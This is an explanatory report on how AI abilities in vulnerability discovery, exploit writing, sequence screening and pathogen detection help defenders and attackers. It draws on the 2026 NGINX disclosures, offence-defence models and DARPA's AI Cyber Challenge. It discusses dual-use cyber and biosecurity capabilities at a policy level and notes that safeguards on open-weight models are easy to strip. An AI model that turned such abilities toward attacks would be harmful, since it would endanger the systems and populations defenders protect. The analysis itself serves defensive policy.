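# Defensive AI capabilities in cybersecurity and biosecurity: which abilities help defenders, and how they can be shared

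## Dual-use abilities and the systems defenders protect

Defensive AI capabilities are abilities of AI systems that help people protect computers from intruders and populations from disease. Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same model can help a defender or an attacker equally well. A defender is anyone with a legitimate duty to protect systems or people, such as the volunteers who maintain an open-source program, a hospital's security team, a company that makes DNA to order or a national health agency. Differential access means giving defenders an AI ability earlier or more fully than other users. However, an ability that reaches defenders may also reach attackers, sometimes by the same route.

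AI that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, as a recent case involving NGINX shows. NGINX is a web server, a program that answers requests from browsers, and it handles traffic for roughly a third of all websites. In November 2026, several security companies disclosed five vulnerabilities in it, flaws that let someone make software do what its owner does not allow. *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) reported that one of the companies, Xint, found four of the five with an automated AI harness, which is software that sets a model to work on a task. A researcher pointed the harness at about 50,000 lines of code. Without human guidance, it produced high-severity findings in 90 minutes and, within another ten, a working exploit, which is a usable way to take advantage of a flaw. F5, the company behind NGINX, then released fixes. A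 criminal with the same harness could have kept the flaws secret instead of reporting them. Other teams independently found two of the same flaws, and one of those teams, Wiz, attributed the overlap to AI's improving ability to trace this kind of bug, which attackers can also use.

Models that predict what a protein does are a comparable case in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the order of the chain largely determines the molecule's shape and function. Models trained on very many known chains can estimate whether an unstudied chain is likely to speed up a reaction, bind to a human cell or act as a toxin. A vaccine team can use these estimates to choose which few candidates to test in the laboratory. Somebody looking for a harmful protein could rank candidates in the same way, but they would still need materials, a laboratory and the skill to make the protein and test it.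 Xint's harness, by contrast, got from source code to a working exploit entirely on computers.

### The life of a software flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. An earlier NGINX flaw, CVE-2026-42945, went through all six phases in the spring of 2026.

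The flaw had been in the code for 18 years. depthfirst, which found it, reports in *NGINX Rift* that its AI platform made the discovery autonomously. F5 confirmed that the flaw was real, but the only source for the claim of autonomy is depthfirst, which sells the platform.

Next comes validation. The finder confirms that the flaw exists before reporting it, often by building a small exploit as proof, and the vendor checks again when the report arrives. Validation matters more when AI is involved, because a model can produce a confident description of a bug that doesn't exist.

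In coordinated disclosure, the finder then tells the vendor privately, so that a patch (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability) can be ready before the public learns of the flaw. depthfirst reported its find to F5 on 21 April, according to The Hacker News (2026). A finder who wants help can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC plans by default to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, unless it negotiates another date with the finder. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to set up a way to receive reports, a private place to write patches, and an embargo list, which names the outsiders who may hear about a flaw early if they keep it secret.

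F5 wrote the patch and released it with a public advisory on 13 May, 22 days after the report. In March, it had taken 14 days to fix a flaw that the security firm Calif found with Anthropic's model Claude. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* lists the report on 10 March and the fix on 24 March.

A flaw is called a zero-day until a patch is released, and an n-day afterwards, while some users have yet to install it. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can read the advisory and compare the old code with the new to see what changed. In May, depthfirst made this even easier by publishing technical details and a demonstration exploit once the fix was out. NCSC Ireland's advisory *F5* (2026) urged organisations on 15 May to install the update with the highest priority, after thorough testing. A day later, the security company VulnCheck saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw on decoy servers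 it runs to attract attackers, as Help Net Security reported in *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)*. VulnCheck also counted about 5.7 million internet-facing servers running a possibly vulnerable version, but thought the number attackers could exploit was much smaller because the flaw is exploitable only under a particular configuration.

Whoever runs the server has to install the fix, and this is slow. Many administrators get NGINX through a Linux distribution and have to wait for its patched package. F5 planned no fix for some very old versions. After the November disclosures, Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026) warned administrators to restart the program after upgrading, since reloading its settings leaves the old code running, and noted that F5 was still working on updates for some other products that contain NGINX. Xint counted 11.94 million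 identifiable NGINX servers at the time, 98.9% of them on affected releases. That percentage is based on version numbers and overstates the exposure, because some servers will have had the fix without a new version number and others do not use the faulty features. CERT-EU's *Critical vulnerabilities in Nginx* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, recommended patching internet-facing machines first. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training body, told Help Net Security that large organisations would probably not manage to patch every copy before exploits appeared.

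So far, AI has sped up the beginning of this chain far more visibly than the end. NGINX's list of security advisories gained two entries in 2025 and 26 in 2026 by mid-November, according to Xint's count in Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX*. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that the developers of the database PostgreSQL delayed a release from 29 October to 19 November to fit in the bug fixes, of which there were 86% more than in the previous version. Finding more flaws helps defenders only if somebody has time to validate them, patch them and install the patches.

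### The four stages of biological defence

Human bodies can't be patched like software, so biological defence relies on several successive barriers. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, told the institute that a strategy against a pandemic-scale attack needs obstacles along the attacker's whole path. Some of these obstacles are controls on information, including what people can learn from AI models, and others are physical, starting with materials.

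A laboratory that wants a gene usually orders it by sending a supplier the sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, from which the supplier makes the DNA. Synthesis screening is the supplier's check on the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms, and if it finds a match, an employee asks who the customer is and what the work is for. Many matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers order pieces of pathogens and harmless organisms share genes with dangerous relatives. The comparison also finds only sequences that resemble those in the databases. An AI model that predicts what a sequence does might help suppliers judge orders that resemble nothing known.

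Screening does nothing about a pathogen that arises naturally and may miss a deliberate one, so the second stage is detection. An ordinary diagnostic test looks for a pathogen that somebody already suspects. Metagenomic surveillance sequences all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so it may reveal an organism that no one was looking for. This produces a large amount of data, and a new virus may make up a tiny share of it, so analysts need software to pick it out. Surveillance can help detect an outbreak earlier, but it cannot prevent the first cases because people must be infected and shedding the virus before it appears in wastewater.

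Medical countermeasures, the third stage, are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests used against a biological threat. AI can help scientists choose a target on the pathogen and design molecules that act on it. Trials and manufacture then add more time. In 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December.

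In outbreak response, the last of these systems, health agencies and hospitals trace contacts, isolate the sick, decide who gets scarce doses first and, if they suspect an attack, help investigators work out who was behind it. Guerra puts considerable weight on identifying the attacker. She thinks safeguards on AI models might stop a lone actor but would not slow a state with a bioweapons programme, though the prospect of early detection and attribution might deter such a state.

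### Which abilities are candidates

The table lists the abilities that come up most often in discussions of AI for defence, with a possible use of each for defenders and for attackers. It does not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before.

| Ability | Defensive use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw discovery | A maintainer finds vulnerabilities before attackers do | An attacker finds them and tells no one |
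| Exploit writing | A tester proves that a flaw is real and urgent | An attacker breaks into a system |
| Patch writing | A maintainer drafts and tests a fix | An attacker learns from a fix what unpatched systems still lack |
| Malware analysis | An analyst works out what a hostile program does | A malware author improves the program |
| Alert triage | A security team ranks warnings and connects related ones | An intruder learns which activity draws attention |
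| Sequence screening | A DNA supplier recognises a dangerous order | A customer learns which orders a supplier would question |
| Pathogen detection | A health agency notices an outbreak early | An attacker learns where surveillance is weak |
| Countermeasure design | Scientists develop a vaccine, drug or test | Someone applies the same knowledge to making a pathogen worse |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | A researcher finds out why an experiment failed | A novice gets past a failure that would have stopped them |

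The rows differ widely in how much they favour defenders. Alert triage favours them strongly because it uses an organisation's own logs, which outsiders do not normally have. The *Issue Brief* on cyber defence from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large AI developers, features triage prominently. It explains that a model can rank alerts by severity and link events that a human responder might never connect, while a person still makes the important decisions. It also acknowledges that models raise false alarms and miss real threats.

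Defenders need exploit writing to validate vulnerabilities, although it looks like the one ability that developers could withhold with little loss. A maintainer with two hundred AI-written bug reports wants to know which of them are real, and a working exploit quickly confirms that a bug is real. Laboratory troubleshooting is hard to separate into safe and dangerous uses because the advice that rescues a student's failed experiment may be exactly what a novice with bad intentions needs, and the question may not reveal its purpose.

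Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit first in cybersecurity, because finding flaws and writing exploits are easier to reduce to fewer steps than monitoring, coordination and repair are.

### What there is to share

A developer who wants to help defenders can share a model, or instead share a tool built on it, the findings it produces, the fixes that follow from those findings, or data.

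Access to the model gives defenders the most. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* reports that some of the teams behind the November finds said they had used AI models and collaborated with OpenAI. A bank with access to a capable model can examine private code that it would never show to an outsider, and can ask follow-up questions. Access also gives the bank, and anyone who steals its login, many of the model's other abilities, including some the bank doesn't need.

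A tool confines the model to one job as long as the user cannot alter the tool, which is not always the case. In May 2026, VulnCheck described an attacker who appeared to be using a customised version of Vulnhuntr, an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, to look for weak installations of a data-centre management program and then plant a back door in them (The Hacker News, *NGINX CVE-2026-42945 Exploited in the Wild, Causing Worker Crashes and Possible RCE*, 2026).

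Findings can be shared without sharing the model or platform that produced them. F5 needed only depthfirst's report, not its platform, to repair NGINX. If a report leaks, it exposes only the flaws it describes, and only until users install the patch. However, someone else decides which code to examine, and the maintainer still has to make the repair. Sharing a finished fix removes most of that work and protects even people who have never heard of the model that helped write it. But attackers can study a released fix to find the flaw and exploit it on systems that haven't been updated, which is known as the n-day problem.

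Data includes reports of current attacks, lists of dangerous sequences, wastewater readings, and the biological datasets scientists use to train new models. A recipient can copy it, and nobody can reliably take it back. Guerra cites human genome data as a precedent for partial sharing, in which managed-access rules let researchers work with sensitive records that are not open to everyone.

### Hosted and open-weight models

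A developer's control over a shared model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests over the internet. This allows the developer to train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that blocks dangerous questions or answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The developer can also suspend users, or tighten the rules later if they prove too loose.

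Safeguards also get in defenders' way. A maintainer who asks for proof that a flaw is exploitable may type exactly what an attacker would, and a cautious model will refuse both. Some developers therefore offer access tiers, which are levels of permission based on a user's verified identity, purpose and security, so that vetted defenders get fewer refusals. Judging the person making the request instead of its wording is some improvement, but it favours organisations with the time and paperwork to get through vetting.

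Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. This helps defenders because a hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records and security logs in the building, and researchers can study or adapt it without asking permission. But the developer can no longer enforce limits on its use. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models, the most advanced at the time. Guerra called removing their safeguards "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either, and that developers should assume people will find ways around any single measure.

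The National Academies report concludes that, in cybersecurity, limits on access may give defenders time but are unlikely to be comprehensive or to last, because advanced abilities will spread through open-weight models and other routes. The value of that time differs between the two fields. Guerra stresses that information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack. A would-be attacker must still obtain materials and make them work. With software, a working exploit can be most of what an attacker needs, and the extra time helps only if administrators use it to install patches.

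## Arguments and models about when an ability favours defenders

In the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed developing defences before weapons, an approach he called differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology that many countries and companies wanted. He thought it more realistic to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by holding back the most dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent groups could build weapons.

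In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned this into a principle for people who fund and regulate research. They described three kinds of technology that can lower the risk from another technology. Safety technologies make the risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people from its effects, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. In pathogen research, these might be better laboratory containment, a vaccine, and a method of studying a virus without growing it live.

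Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means putting much more effort into technologies that make attacks harder, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. He also wanted defences that work without a central authority deciding who the good people are. An air filter, for example, protects everyone in the room without anyone vetting them. Access programmes for restricted AI models fit Bostrom's version of the idea better, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender.

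The main objection to all three versions is that many abilities don't belong on either list. For example, a government that funds better flaw discovery as a defensive technology also funds progress that attackers can copy.

One reply is that some abilities favour defenders far more than flaw discovery does. Software that installs patches faster, for instance, is of almost no use to an attacker. Another is that even a fully dual-use ability can protect people if defenders get it early enough to repair the flaws it finds. This is the reasoning behind differential access, which works only if defenders use the head start.

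The same ability may also help one side more because the two sides use it for different tasks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that creating a password differs from cracking one, and that slipping a malicious edit into code differs from spotting it. Defenders also design their own networks and can monitor them. They can run a large model on their own servers, whereas an intruder may have to use a small one to avoid being noticed.

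These replies show that a dual-use ability can help one side more than the other. But someone still has to work out which side that is for each ability, and the answer may change as the ability improves.

### More investment can help attackers first and defenders later

The offence-defence balance is how the cost and success of attacking compare with those of defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They model a conflict as a function F(A, D), the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. If both sides double their investment and the attacker's expected success rises, growth has favoured offence, even though the ratio of their investments is unchanged.

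Their intuitive example is a border wall. Walling off half the border gives a country very little protection, because invaders can go around the end. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it much more than twice as useful.

For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe count the flaws that attackers find and defenders miss. Suppose a system has N flaws and each side finds a random selection of them. Defenders who find D flaws miss a fraction (N − D)/N of the total, so they will miss, on average, A × (N − D)/N of the A flaws that attackers find. If both sides find the same share p of the flaws, this number is N × p × (1 − p). It rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls, reaching zero when both sides find them all.

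When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly every flaw the attackers find is new to the defenders. When both search hard, few flaws are known to only one side.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this rise and fall will occur whenever four conditions hold:

- Attacks fail at any weak point that the defender covers fully.
- The defender can cover every weak point by spending enough.
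- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can expect to find at least one gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some individual point.

They think missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. A ship's interceptors would interfere with one another long before they filled the sky around the ship, so adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

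It is uncertain whether software meets that condition. In the simple version of their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear while the two sides are searching. Real developers add flaws with every release, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defence is clearly favoured in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. They also treat a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, but the NGINX disclosures showed that dealing with a flaw can take longer than finding it.

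### What happens when defenders don't fix what they find

The following illustration is the author's own, with invented numbers, and adds repair to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. A piece of software has N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them and defenders find a share d. Defenders then fix a share r of the flaws they find, where fixing a flaw includes installing the patch on the systems at risk. If all of this happens independently, the probability that defenders have closed any given flaw is d × r, and the number open to attack is

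N × a × (1 − d × r).

The table uses N = 1,000 and assumes that both sides are equally good at searching, so a = d = p. The two sides search independently in the rows marked "by chance" and find exactly the same flaws in the rows marked "complete".

| Share of found flaws that defenders fix | Overlap between the two sides' finds | Open flaws at p = 0.1 | Open flaws at p = 0.5 | Open flaws at p = 0.9 |
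|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | By chance | 90 | 250 | 90 |
| 80% | By chance | 92 | 300 | 252 |
| 30% | By chance | 97 | 425 | 657 |
| 100% | Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Complete | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| 30% | Complete | 70 | 350 | 630 |

If attackers and defenders share a search tool but search independently, the effect of improving the tool depends on how many flaws defenders patch. When defenders patch every flaw they find, the number of unpatched flaws known to attackers rises as the share each side finds grows from a tenth to half, then falls back to its starting level by the time each side finds nine-tenths. When defenders patch only 30% of the flaws they find, the number keeps rising, and it is nearly seven times as high when each side finds nine-tenths of the flaws as when each finds a tenth.

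If attackers and defenders find the same share p of the flaws, and defenders fix a share r of those they find, the number of open flaws is N(p − rp²). This number changes with p at the rate N(1 − 2rp), so it peaks at p = 1/(2r). Since p cannot exceed 1, the number peaks before p reaches 1 only if r is greater than one half. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, every improvement in a tool that both sides share makes them less safe.

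Even once the number of open flaws starts to fall, defenders may be worse off than they were at the start. At r = 0.8, the number peaks at about 312 and falls to 200 if both sides find every flaw, which is more than double the starting level of 92 at p = 0.1. Defenders who found every flaw would have to fix about 91% of them to get below that starting level.

The formula also shows what restricting access could achieve. Suppose both sides find half the flaws and defenders fix 30% of those they find, which leaves 425 open. If only the defenders get a better model and find 90%, 365 stay open. If the attackers instead lose access to their model and find only 10%, while the defenders stay at 50%, only 85 do. When patching is slow, keeping an ability away from attackers helps far more than improving the defenders' search, though it may also be much harder.

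If attackers and defenders use the same model, they may find more of the same flaws than they would by chance. If they find exactly the same flaws, the formula becomes N × p × (1 − r), which gives a lower number than the independent version whenever p is below 1 and defenders fix anything. But unless defenders fix everything, the number now rises steadily with p over its whole range. At 30% patching and 90% discovery, complete overlap reduces the number of open flaws only from 657 to 630.

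Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders discover favours defenders, and they suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more in what they find than human searchers do. The amount of overlap in practice remains unclear. They cite a 2017 RAND analysis that supports the view that attackers seldom rediscover flaws defenders have found. In NGINX, however, other teams independently found two of the flaws that AI tools had found, though one heavily examined program is weak evidence about software in general.

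### Slow installation, endless flaws and growing backlogs

Shared discoveries protect defenders only if the patch arrives before the attack, and the formula leaves out timing. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled the race between patching and exploitation that begins when a flaw becomes public. They used older data on how quickly people write patches, install them and write exploits, and focused on the roughly 22% of cases in which the patch comes after disclosure. In their baseline, half of the affected systems have the patch after about 100 days. The share of systems that someone could exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

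They then varied the speeds. Writing patches instantly made little difference, because most of the delay comes from installing them. Instant exploits had a large effect, since they left every system open to attack on the day of disclosure. Installing patches five times faster helped more than writing them instantly, and it greatly shortened the exposure even when exploits were instant. The data predate today's AI tools, so the percentages are out of date, but the ranking of these changes should hold as long as installation remains the slowest step, as it was for NGINX in 2026.

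Lohn and Jackson also give a reason to doubt that defenders can use up the supply of flaws. In their model, the number of new flaws a searcher finds each week falls over time t as C × t^(−α), where C is roughly the starting rate and α measures how quickly discoveries slow. For simple fuzzing, in which software feeds a program random variations of an input until it crashes, α was between 2 and 4, and discoveries nearly stopped within months. For a crowd of human bug hunters, α was about 0.4. At that value, doubling the total search effort raises the number of flaws found by about half, and the total never levels off. Real software must have a finite number of flaws, but the human searchers showed no sign of exhausting them.

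If AI systems search as creatively as people do, the shift towards defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe predict could be a long way off. Lohn and Jackson conclude that a fast search for flaws before release helps defenders more than a creative search that keeps finding them for years afterwards. The same discovery tool therefore helps defenders more when a developer runs it on code before anyone has installed it.

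Defenders sometimes need a different ability from the one attackers use. Lohn and Jackson's other example is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into letting an intruder in. In their baseline, an attacker's best campaign against an organisation has a 28% chance of getting in without anyone raising the alarm. If AI writes messages as convincing as those that skilled humans tailor to their victims, the chance rises to 84%. An automated detector that recognises a quarter of these messages brings it back to 28%, although Lohn and Jackson consider such a detector an optimistic assumption. Access to the writing ability itself helps defenders little, except for training staff and testing detectors.

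When AI does find flaws quickly, the reports form a queue, which *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) analyses using queueing theory. The backlog stays under control only if, on average, genuine findings arrive more slowly than the organisation can fix them. A team that can fix 40 flaws a month but receives 120 falls another 80 behind every month. In Faghani's model, overload also makes the team worse at choosing what to fix, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. The model also has AI giving attackers working exploits sooner.

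Faghani distinguishes a temporary surge in discovered flaws from a permanent one. Old code contains many flaws, and a good search tool may find many of them at once. After those run out, the tool can find only the flaws that developers newly add. In the long run, then, repair has to keep up with new code, and faster discovery matters less than it did at the start. The surge could still do a lot of damage before then.

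In Faghani's simulation of 260 connected systems, both the backlog and the number of compromised systems grew as discovery became up to ten times faster. Faghani did not fit the simulation to data from real organisations, so it shows how an overload could develop but does not estimate how large it would be.

### Why different defenders get different results

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks cyber conflict is too varied for a single verdict. He collected nine existing arguments that it favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 claims about its general character, then considered how AI might change each one. He ended up with a list of 44 expected effects. Eleven concern the software and networks that people will have to protect, ten concern hardening systems before an attack, eight concern tactics during an attack, four concern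 attackers' incentives and the chance of identifying them, and eleven concern the role of cyberattacks in international crises.

Many of the effects could help either attackers or defenders. AI may write more or less secure code than people do. It may help investigators identify an attacker from scattered clues, but also help the attacker imitate another group's style. Lohn describes the evaluations as preliminary. Adding up the effects on each side would not show which side benefits more, because faster triage of alerts and the loss of manual controls in a power station are hardly comparable.

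In the policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn expects AI to make systems harder to break into as long as defenders using AI can keep up with the discovery of new flaws. To improve the odds, he wants developers to reward reliability over originality, because defenders need systems that can change thousands of settings without a mistake, while attackers can tolerate many failures to find one new idea that works. He also recommends funding software that engineers can mathematically prove is secure, and live patching, which updates a system without a restart. Both would help defenders much more than attackers.

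An average across all defenders can also hide large losses for some of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) distinguishes leading-edge organisations, such as the big technology companies, from "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If both sides in the illustration above go from finding half the flaws to finding 90%, an organisation that fixes 90% of its known flaws goes from 275 open flaws to 171, while one that fixes 30% goes from 425 to 657.

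Murphy and Stone's argument depends even more on the cost of an attack. Until recently, skilled people had to do much of the work, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. A company with poor security could be fairly safe because it wasn't worth attacking. For example, using invented figures, nobody will spend $20,000 of skilled labour on an attack likely to earn $5,000, but if AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. The company then loses the protection of being an unattractive target, even though its defences haven't changed.

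Trailing-edge organisations get some help from others, as when a large cloud provider improves its security and its customers benefit without doing much themselves. But Murphy and Stone note that those customers often run enough software of their own to need their own defences too. It therefore matters whether an access programme reaches the maintainers and suppliers that small organisations depend on, because a small firm with access to a powerful model may have nobody to act on the results.

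In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) judged that AI had on balance helped defenders up to that point, by letting them monitor more activity and respond in real time. Withers gave three reasons why this might reverse. First, a defender may be unable to afford to examine every system with the most capable models, while an attacker can concentrate on one. Second, fully automating attacks, from reconnaissance to damage, would remove the need for months of skilled labour. Third, unreliable AI would hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to keep services running and many attackers don't care what else they break.

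The cost argument is weaker for shared software than for code that only one company uses, because one thorough examination of NGINX can protect every site whose administrators install the fixes. The argument about automation has become stronger since September 2025, when Withers described as nascent the ability of AI systems to carry out complex, multistep operations on their own. Xint's unaided exploit for NGINX has since shown somewhat more ability than that, although it covers only part of a full attack.

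The National Academies report predicts that attackers will benefit first. It suggests that in the longer term, continuous AI-driven defence, better testing and better system design could shift the balance towards defenders, provided that investment and coordination continue. It compares this to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Secure development practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance came only after major breaches.

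This sequence resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve but doesn't confirm it. The National Academies' experts reason from how easily each side can automate its tasks, while Garfinkel and Dafoe reason from how many flaws only the attackers know about. The National Academies report is also a rapid expert consultation, which makes no formal findings. It warns that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, so it would be hard to tell when the balance had begun to shift.

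### How biology differs

The patching formula does not apply well to biology, where, as Murphy and Stone observe, an attacker needs a laboratory and not just a laptop. Most of the work remains once an attacker has the information, so an ability such as laboratory troubleshooting, which removes a practical obstacle, is more worrying than one that produces more ideas.

Defenders are also slow in biosecurity. A software company can copy a patch for almost nothing, but a vaccine manufacturer has to make every dose, after trials have shown that the vaccine is safe and effective. A faster design tool would have brought Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine forward by a few days at most. AI would help more by picking candidates that are more likely to succeed in trials, or designs that are easier to manufacture.

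Having the better model may not be enough to keep defenders safe. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) counts biotechnology among the domains that particularly favour offence. For example, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker one. This is a judgement about plausibility and could be wrong for particular threats. But a head start of several months helps vaccine researchers less if the vaccine takes a year.

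Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions are still useful here. A vaccine against one virus covers only one of an unknown number of weak points, so developing vaccines one at a time is unlikely to cover them all. Cleaner indoor air, good masks and metagenomic surveillance work without knowing the pathogen in advance, and each covers part of the risk from many pathogens. They are also among the technologies that best fit Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration, because they are of very little use to an attacker.

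Another difficulty is that the models measure success by averages, which can hide the worst cases. An average of 90 open flaws in 1,000 might be tolerable if most of them lead to thefts or outages that people can recover from. But a single pathogen that spreads between people could do more harm than all the other attempts combined. Even a little help to attackers may therefore be a strong argument against sharing a biological ability, particularly if no remedy could arrive in time.

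### Questions for judging an ability

The arguments above suggest five questions to ask about an ability before sharing it.

- Who can use it? Outsiders can do little with alert triage, but anyone with a copy of the code can search an open-source program for flaws. The answer also depends on money and staff, since an ability that only the largest companies can afford does little for trailing-edge organisations.
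- Who can act on its output first? A developer who finds a flaw before release can remove it before an attacker has anything to attack. Once the software is in use, an attacker may need only a working exploit, while the defender needs a patch and the cooperation of many administrators.
- Can defenders deploy a remedy? If they fix fewer than half of the flaws they find, better discovery on both sides leaves them worse off in the illustration above. In biology, a remedy has to get through trials and manufacture before it protects anyone.
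- Does the output itself show how to attack? An exploit does, and so does a detailed flaw report until users have installed the fix. A ranked list of suspicious logins gives away much less, and a warning that a virus has appeared in wastewater gives an attacker almost nothing to copy.
- What does it add to existing tools? If attackers can already do the same thing with free software, withholding the ability costs defenders something and protects few people. If it removes the step at which most attackers fail, even a modest improvement may matter.

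Whether an ability favours defenders depends on the setting as much as on the ability itself. When a company runs a flaw-finding model on its own unreleased code, it sees the results first and can fix the flaws it finds before anyone installs the product. When the same model is used on an old program that runs on millions of machines, its results may be just as accurate, but the maintainers have to reach every administrator before an attacker with a similar model finds the same flaw.

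## Controlled tests of finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws

In a controlled test of finding and fixing flaws, the organisers know in advance where at least some of the flaws are. They either plant new flaws in a program or take an old version whose flaws the developers have since repaired, then give an AI system a fixed budget to work on it. They can then count the flaws the system missed, which nobody can do for a live program such as NGINX.

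Most of the marking in these tests is automated. To show that a flaw is real, the AI system submits an input that should make the program misbehave, usually by crashing, and the organisers run the program on that input to check. To check a patch, they rebuild the program with it, try the same input again and run the program's ordinary tests in case the patch broke something else.

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually needs more than a crash. Building an exploit that reads private data or takes over a machine can take much more work, and getting from that machine to the rest of an organisation's network can take more still. Researchers use different tests for these abilities, and a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

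### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The targets were real open-source programs of the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). An earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial computer system.

Seven of the 42 original teams reached the final. Each had built a "cyber reasoning system", which combines language models with older testing tools and works without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *SoK*. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored challenges came from 24 programs, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted 63 flaws in these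 programs. Most were new imitations of old flaws, written so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. A third of the challenges required searching a whole program, and the rest required checking a recent change.

The scoring favoured repair, with up to six points for a working patch and up to two for an input that triggered a flaw. Teams also earned up to one point for judging correctly whether an automated warning was genuine, and gained or lost up to seven for linking their findings about a single flaw. Late submissions earned less, and frequent mistakes reduced a team's total. The organisers tested every patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, which is a harder test than using only the input the patch's author had found.

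The published results differ because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. At the award ceremony, programme manager Andrew Carney used a total of 70 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The organisers later revised the total to 63, and an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected percentages.

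| Measure | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first count | Final, corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The teams patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%, though one sentence in DARPA's announcement describes that figure as a share of the flaws they identified. They patched 80% of the 54 they found. These totals combine the work of seven systems, so a maintainer who ran only one should expect it to find and patch fewer flaws.

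The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. It also counted 11 patches, all for Java. The maintainers of one C program had already found and fixed one of these flaws on their own. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a patch, a triggering input or a correctly judged warning, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. A single careful user would probably pay less per patch, because seven teams were paying to do the same work and their spending also covered the discovery of real flaws.

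### What the scores measured

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, which came second. Zhang and colleagues examined the code and logs of all seven systems and concluded that reliability explained most of the differences in score. Preparing the network analyser Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems that finished second and third. The last-placed system ran out of memory early on and never recovered. Theori would have come second without its penalties for wrong submissions.

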